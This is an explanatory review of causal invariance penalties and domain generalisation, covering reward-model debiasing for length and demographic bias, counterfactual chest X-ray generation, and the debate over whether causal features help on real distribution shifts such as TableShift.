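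Wang and colleagues also measured discrimination by age, race and gender, after sorting answers into 60 demographic bins. The average discrimination score, where lower is better, fell from 0.121 with the ordinary reward model to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the marginal one. On length bias, they report that both the conditional and marginal versions outperformed an ordinary reward model with an explicit length penalty, and that stronger MMD penalties moved shorter answers up the ranking.

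### When corrections cost accuracy

Good answers are sometimes longer for good reasons, so a reward model whose scores are independent of length has to undervalue some of them, as the marginal penalty did with the toxic comments. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that two existing corrections for length often improved accuracy where people had preferred the shorter answer but reduced it where they had preferred the longer one. The paper's own method, which changes the activity of selected neurons while the reward model is in use, avoided this trade-off for length. For a bias related to paragraphs, however, it reduced accuracy on the cases it should have helped.

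*One Bias After Another* (2026) cites similar evidence that length corrections often "overcorrect". Its goal is narrower: length may be associated with the score overall, but should not affect the scores of equally correct answers. This is close to the conditional penalty, with correctness in place of the preference label. The paper tests this on school mathematics, where a solution can be longer without being wrong. It reports that removing a length signal from the reward model's internal features closed the score gaps without reducing the model's ordinary accuracy.

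All these methods require someone to name the unwanted attribute. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid this by splitting the reward model's features into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part. Only the causal part determines the score, and a penalty limits how much information that part can hold. They train a second predictor to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, while training the network to make those predictions fail. They report more accurate reward models, and scores that respond less to length and flattery.

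However, it isn't clear why this should separate causes from correlates. If length predicts preferences in the training data, the second predictor can use it, so training favours removing length from the non-causal part and keeping it in the causal part. The limit on information favours features that predict preferences efficiently, and length may well be one of them.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) strengthens a wanted signal instead of penalising an unwanted one. It measures how well one can reconstruct a prompt's intent from the answer, and adds this measure to the reward model's training. Accuracy on a standard benchmark rose by 3.6% for a model with 9 billion parameters. This approach should give lower scores to long answers that stray from the question, but it offers no obvious protection against padding that stays on topic.

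### Penalties on generated counterfactuals

If somebody can produce the missing version of an input, a penalty can compare the two predictions directly:

ordinary loss + λ · average difference between f(x) and f(x′)

where x′ is the altered copy. Garg and colleagues did this for toxicity classifiers in 2019 by swapping words that name a group. This avoids both the choice between marginal and conditional penalties and the problem of matching distributions that hide individual differences. In the three-variable example, a squared penalty on pairs that differ only in X2 is again a penalty on b2 alone. The difficulty is in making the copies. Veitch and colleagues note that realistic altered texts are often hard to obtain, and that models may not generalise from them.

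*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to make the copies. The model first lists the qualities that should matter for a prompt, such as factual accuracy, and then rewrites answers to change one quality at a time. The training data also include pairs of answers that differ mainly in irrelevant ways, labelled as ties. Nobody has to list the irrelevant attributes, but the method relies on the language model's judgement of what is relevant.

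A tie label is itself a kind of penalty. If we count a tie as half a win for each answer, the preference loss for a score difference of d is

log(exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2)) ≈ log 2 + d²/8

so for small differences it acts like a squared penalty on the gap between the scores.

#### Medical images

Image generators can also produce altered copies. In an early example, Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020, *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*) generated images with randomly changed viewpoints and backgrounds and added them to a classifier's training data. The classifier recognised 39.3% of the objects in a test set designed to break the associations between objects and these factors, over nine percentage points more than the previously published result. Generating more images without deliberately changing these factors would have reproduced the original associations.

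In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (September 2026), Xing, Rasal and colleagues built a generator that produces counterfactual X-rays for individual patients. It uses a structural causal model in which the image depends on the view, the patient's age and sex, and fluid around the lungs. The generator infers the noise that would explain a particular X-ray, changes one cause, and recreates the image with the same noise.

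Xing and colleagues trained classifiers to detect fluid in X-rays, using data in which fluid was artificially associated with the X-ray view. Such an association can arise in hospitals because very ill patients are often X-rayed lying down. With the strongest association, changing only the view changed 59.3% of an ordinary classifier's predictions. Adding copies of the training images with the view switched reduced this to 11.5%, about the same as for a classifier trained without the association. Repeating examples of the rarer combinations of fluid and view worked less well, as did standard augmentation such as rotation.

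This method adds training examples rather than a penalty, but both approaches depend on the generator changing only the intended attribute. In the paper's main comparison, a separate classifier detected the new view in 99.6% of the altered images, but the patient's original fluid status in only 72.6%. Some of those mismatches may be the classifier's mistakes. Any mismatches that are not mean that the training data contain wrong labels, and part of the remaining 11.5% may reflect real changes in the images.

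Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, use generated X-rays to evaluate trained classifiers. They make 16 versions of each patient's image, covering two sexes and eight ages, and measure how the predictions vary. When they made classifiers more biased in nine steps, their best error measure rose in 8.66 of the steps on average, and the ordinary error in 6.33. They train the image generator, but not the classifiers, with a causal penalty. It measures how much the cause predicted from the image changes when an intervention changes its effect, since the cause should stay the same. No experiment tests the generator without this penalty, so its contribution is unknown.

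### Penalising differences between a language model's answers

Even a small bias in a reward model can grow during training. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, studied this with about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. They separated the pairs where race or gender should not affect the answer from those where it might, as in some medical questions. Their reward model gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt described a white or male person.

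The starting point was a small language model trained on conversations that never mentioned people. The model was even-handed but not very helpful. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it more helpful and more biased. This method compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average scores. It never compares answers to one of the two prompts with answers to the other, so it can't correct a reward model that prefers different styles for different groups.

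Demir and colleagues tested four additions to this training. The simplest penalty on scores is

½ · (average score for one prompt − average score for the other)²

which is half the squared MMD with k(a, b) = a·b. But adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the preference loss unchanged, so a gap between prompts may mean nothing. (Wang and colleagues' bins also mix scores from different prompts.) The most elaborate version therefore swaps the demographic words in one set of answers and scores both sets under the same prompt.

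| Method | What it does | Typical remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Response Matching | Penalises differences in next-word probabilities | Inserts short demographic phrases |
| Reward Symmetrization | Averages each answer's score under both prompts | Adds whole paragraphs about demographics |
| Reward Expectation Matching | Penalises the gap in average scores | Changes the advice or its framing for one group |
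| Transformed Reward Expectation Matching | Penalises the gap under the same prompt | Adds unnecessary comments or disclaimers |

Three other language models rated the last method's written answers highest. All four methods kept most of the gain in helpfulness. Response Matching did well on tests with fixed answer choices but much worse in free text, so a test of yes-or-no decisions could have missed its failures.

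The methods all slowed the growth of bias over 1,000 training steps, but none kept the model as even-handed as it was at the start. With Reward Expectation Matching, the gap in yes-or-no decisions still ended up much larger than it began. The biased reward model stayed the same throughout, so training kept rewarding different answers for different groups while the penalties discouraged this.

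## Causal features and invariance penalties tested on real distribution shifts

In many of the successful experiments so far, researchers created the misleading association themselves, for example by colouring digits or inserting a phrase into answers. This is a reasonable way to check that a penalty works as intended, but it doesn't measure how often moving to a new hospital or state breaks the associations in real data, and therefore how much a penalty would help in practice. Several groups have tested this by training models in some environments and measuring their accuracy in others. Few methods have clearly beaten ordinary training in these tests, and researchers disagree about why.

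### Ordinary training on the standard benchmarks

Researchers call this problem "domain generalisation" and the environments "domains". *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) criticised earlier papers for using different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings, which made fair comparisons difficult. It introduced DomainBed, a common test with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing settings. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz implemented ERM carefully, it did as well as the best specialised methods on all the datasets. They also argued that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. This matters a lot for IRM and V-REx, which depend heavily on the penalty weight.

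WILDS is a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts, such as medical images from different hospitals. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) compared published results on four of its datasets and found that most methods, including IRM, performed about as well as ERM. The paper's own method outperformed ERM on almost all of these datasets, but its developers had an interest in that result.

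TableShift (2023), which covers tables of personal data such as census and hospital records, led to a similar conclusion, according to *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024). Ordinary training has also done well in more recent results. In the 2026 gene-perturbation experiment, for instance, least squares usually beat the penalised model when there were plenty of training cells.

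### Restricting models to causal features

A penalty could fail on these benchmarks simply because it doesn't find the causal features. Nastl and Hardt avoided this problem by choosing the features by hand. They sorted the features of 16 prediction tasks, 14 from TableShift and two from other work, with the help of published research and a medical practitioner.

A feature counted as "causal" only if it almost certainly affects the target and the target is unlikely to affect it. "Arguably causal" features included these, as well as features that might affect the target and features that both affect it and are affected by it. "Anti-causal" features were effects of the target. For diabetes, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can increase a patient's weight. High blood pressure was anti-causal.

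| Task | Environments differ in | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | US region | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | Education | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | US region | 54 | 36 | 8 | – |
| Hospital mortality | Type of insurance | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |

For each set of features, they trained boosted trees, several kinds of neural network and methods designed for distribution shifts. They tried 50 settings per method and kept the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. The main results required about 42,000 models.

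On all 16 tasks, the models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training environments and the new one, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features came next, and those with the causal features came last. The gaps varied a lot between tasks. In the new environment, the best models for diabetes all scored roughly 82.5% to 83.5%, whichever features they used, and always predicting the more common label did about as well. For income, accuracies ranged from about 60% to 80%.

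Causal features did not make accuracy more stable either. On seven tasks, models with all the features lost significantly less accuracy between environments than models with only the causal ones. Also on seven tasks, the models with causal features did little more than predict the more common label for everyone. Such a model's accuracy changes with how common that label is, even if the relationships between features and target stay the same.

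Adding effects of the target to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment on all five tasks. Used alone, the effects predicted no better than a constant guess in the training environments, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the new one. Adding them may help because effects of the target, like X2 in the three-variable example, reveal changes that affect the target directly.

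Eight tasks had enough training environments to test IRM, REx and three other causal methods. None of the five methods beat standard models with the arguably causal features. Algorithms that try to find causes from data did not help either, and usually found none. One listed the number of weeks a person had worked as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly an effect.

#### Checking for misclassified features

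Nastl and Hardt had probably misclassified some features, so they trained another 468,000 models as a check. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of the features for each task. Almost none of the smaller sets beat the full set in the new environment.

The exception was the task of predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. Some subsets of the features did better than the full set, but all of those subsets excluded the skill being tested, such as rounding. That skill clearly affects whether a pupil answers correctly, so this exception doesn't support causal predictors.

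#### Why the theory may not apply

Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the worst-case guarantee for the causal predictor but doubt that real tables of personal data meet its conditions. The guarantee requires that the features include every direct cause of the target and that the new environment differ only through interventions on the features. They also note that causal effects can differ between places, citing studies in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California.

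One proposed explanation for the success of ordinary training is that environments may differ only in how common each combination of feature values is. In that case, the best classifier for one environment is the best for all of them, and boosted trees often get close to it when there are only a few features.

Nastl and Hardt mention two cases in which causal methods might help: the pneumonia project and a set of hospital records whose computer system changed in 2008. Models trained on the raw measurements became much less accurate after the change, while models whose inputs experts had grouped into clinical concepts remained fairly accurate. They point out that this supports causal modelling only if the clinical concepts reflect causal relationships.

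### Hidden confounding as an explanation

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes both the success of ERM and the value of extra features to hidden confounders. In this account, environments differ in the distribution of a hidden variable U. If U affects only the features, and the features cause the target, the distribution of the target given the features stays the same across environments. If U affects only the target, and the target causes the features, the distribution of the features given the target stays the same. Many methods rely on one of these two invariances, but neither holds if U affects both the features and the target.

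A small invented example shows the consequences. Suppose that

X = U + noise

Y = X − 2U + noise

where both noises have variance 1, and U is −2 in one training environment and +2 in another of equal size. Within each environment, Y rises by one unit for each unit of X. But the environment with the higher values of X has lower values of Y, so least squares on the pooled data gives X a weight of −0.6. This kind of reversal is known as Simpson's paradox.

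| Model | Weight on X | Error, training | Error, new environment with U = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | −0.6 | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| True effect of X | 1.0 | 17.0 | 65.0 |
| Anchor regression, γ → ∞ | −1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| X and the environment's average of X | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

X is a direct cause of Y, but using it with its true effect is by far the worst option because the model is missing U, the other cause. IRMv1 and V-REx do not improve on least squares because the two training environments have the same error and the same best weight, so both penalties are already zero. Reddy and colleagues observed similar behaviour from IRM, V-REx and GroupDRO in a simulation of Simpson's paradox.

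The last row of the table corresponds to their recommendation to give the model summary statistics of the environment, such as the average and spread of X. They also recommend adding features correlated with U, even if those features have no effect on the target. In their simulated data, the error fell as they added more of these features. This could explain why models that use all the features do so well.

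#### The information formula

Reddy and colleagues also derive a formula for how much information the predictions carry about the target:

information in the predictions = information in the features within environments − information that the predictions fail to use

Here "features" means the model's internal features. The formula does not reward invariance, so it favours models that learn how features relate to the target in each environment.

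However, the proof drops a term that is not zero in general. This term in the exact formula is the difference between what the features reveal about the environment before and after we know the target. Reddy and colleagues remove it by assuming two inequalities, one of which implies that it is at most zero and the other that it is at least zero. In the example above, the term is not zero because X and Y each give a good indication of the environment, so X adds much less information about the environment once we know Y.

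#### Results on eight real datasets

Reddy and colleagues looked for hidden confounding in real data by measuring four kinds of shift on eight TableShift datasets, and found all four in every dataset. Their estimates of how much the target's dependence on the features changes are around 2 on seven of the datasets, which can't be right because a yes-or-no target can carry at most 1 bit of information. The shifts could also come from something other than hidden confounding, such as separate changes to the features and to the mechanism that produces the target.

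The accuracies are easier to interpret. The table gives their averages in per cent. The first row is XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees.

| Method | Training environments, all features | New environment, causal features | New environment, arguably causal | New environment, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.2 | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 83.6 | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
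| GroupDRO | 78.4 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 71.2 | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 59.7 | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

In the new environment, every method did worst when it used only the causal features. But three of the five did slightly better with the arguably causal features than with all features, so removing features that are unlikely to be causes did little harm and sometimes helped.

The table probably exaggerates the weakness of the penalties, because each figure is an average over five random choices of settings. When Reddy and colleagues tuned three of the methods on five datasets, the ordinary network reached 80.9% accuracy in the new environment, GroupDRO 79.6% and IRM 65.5%. But on three datasets IRM's accuracy was the same to two decimal places in all five training runs, which suggests that it predicted the same label for everybody. On the diabetes dataset it averaged 43%, against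 83% for the ordinary network. These results show that IRM is hard to train, but they are weak evidence of whether an invariant model would have done well.

### A simulation with stronger interventions

Visentin and Cheridito (2025), in *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows*, tested what happens as interventions become stronger. They call a predictor G-causal if it uses only the target's direct causes in a known causal graph G. They prove that the best G-causal predictor has the lowest worst-case loss over all interventions that leave the target's mechanism unchanged, provided the causes stay within their original range. An earlier version of the theorem covered only squared error.

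Visentin and Cheridito simulated a random linear system with ten variables and Gaussian noise. Each variable had a 50% chance of influencing each later one, and the fifth and sixth variables were the targets. One regression model used only the direct causes of the targets, and the other used all eight non-target variables. They then repeatedly picked one of the eight at random and changed how it depended on its causes. They measured the strength of this intervention by the average size of the change in the variable's value.

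Under weak interventions, the model with all the variables benefited from the extra information. As the interventions became stronger, its worst-case error rose quickly, but its median error hardly changed. The causal model's worst-case error stayed about the same.

The structure of the simulation can explain this difference. A regression on all the other variables becomes wrong only if the intervention changes a variable that one of the targets directly affects. Only the last four variables can be effects of the targets, and each has a 75% chance of being one. On average, only three of the eight possible interventions make the regression wrong, so the median reflects the interventions that don't.

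They found a similar pattern in a simulated investment problem with 100 stocks and 20 market factors. Nastl and Hardt also ran simulations in which causal features did best only after a strong shift. The three-variable example behaves the same way when X2 shifts.

These results are therefore compatible with those from real data. A benchmark with one new environment per task resembles a single draw from the simulation, which will often be harmless. The simulation also favours the causal model, because Visentin and Cheridito gave it the correct graph and access to every direct cause. According to Reddy and colleagues, real data usually lack some of the causes.

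### The dispute over the benchmarks

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, a reply to Nastl and Hardt, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined the original measurements of how much each feature's relationship with the target changed between environments. On the three datasets where models trained only on causal features had done worst compared with models trained on all features, many of the features labelled causal or arguably causal had the largest changes. On the income dataset, these included race and place of birth. For many of the other features, the relationship hardly changed.

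Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the labels were wrong or that there were hidden confounders. If so, the study didn't test causal predictors under the conditions in which they should work in theory. However, the association between one cause and the target can also change when the other causes become more or less common, so an unstable feature isn't necessarily mislabelled.

Nastl and Hardt's robustness checks answer part of this criticism by showing that mislabelling a single feature would not have changed their conclusion. Several mistakes at once are harder to rule out, because they tested only 500 random subsets of the 23 income features, out of roughly 8 million possible subsets. They had also acknowledged that confounding was possible. They can reply that anyone who wants to use causal features in practice will face the same uncertainty, even with the help of published research.

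Machlanski and colleagues also ran a small simulation with

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature and r is a list of features they call non-causal. In training, s is 1. When s is also 1 in the test data, the model with all the features does better. When s is −1, the model with only x does better. If x and r are uncorrelated, the change happens at s = 0.5, so the association has to lose more than half its strength before it does more harm than good.

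But this equation makes r a direct cause of y under the usual definition of a structural causal model, and the effect of r changes sign. The simulation therefore shows that unstable features are risky, but not that causes are stable. Machlanski and colleagues say that effects of the target can be stable across the environments in a study, and that a clearly measured effect may be more useful than a noisily measured cause.

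#### Accuracy on the line

On many domain generalisation benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in new ones, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that this happens because the datasets contain no shifts that make spurious correlations harmful, so they don't test the problem they are meant to test.

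In the three-variable example, least squares predicts better than the causal predictor in normal operation but worse when somebody sets X2 at random. When somebody sets X1 at random instead, least squares still predicts better. A benchmark where the better model in training is almost always the better one in a new environment resembles the intervention on X1, so ERM should do well on it.

Coloured MNIST does contain the failure, because the relationship between colour and label is reversed in its test environment. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that the methods it compared did badly there. When it added an environment with the same reversal, the worst accuracy came much closer to the typical one. Adding another environment where colour matched the label did not have this effect.

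A benchmark's average can also hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the test data of widely used benchmarks and found groups of similar examples on which accuracy on the line breaks down. So even where the average looks reassuring, a model may rely on associations that fail for some of the people or objects in the data. But because their method searches for such groups, the results don't show how often these failures would occur in use.

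Image benchmarks have another weakness, which may make ordinary training look better than it is. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) warns that networks often start from weights trained on other images, which can leak information about the supposedly unseen environment. Larger training sets have increased this risk. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) notes that datasets collected from the web cover so many kinds of image that they may include the test environment, so a model that does well may simply have seen similar examples before. This concern doesn't apply to Nastl and Hardt's tabular datasets, because they trained the models only on data from the training environments.

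#### What would settle the dispute

Nastl and Hardt put the burden on advocates of causal methods to find real datasets where these methods succeed. They acknowledge that this will probably require new benchmarks, and mention promising results on photographs of wild animals. Salaudeen, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, answers that models do need to be more robust to spurious correlations in some critical situations, and that researchers too often assume ordinary training on very large datasets will be enough.

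Testing causal methods only on datasets where ERM fails would make them look more useful than they generally are. Researchers can use such datasets to find out whether a penalty works once an association breaks. To measure how often associations break, they need to choose new environments without first checking how ERM performs there, as in most of Nastl and Hardt's tasks.
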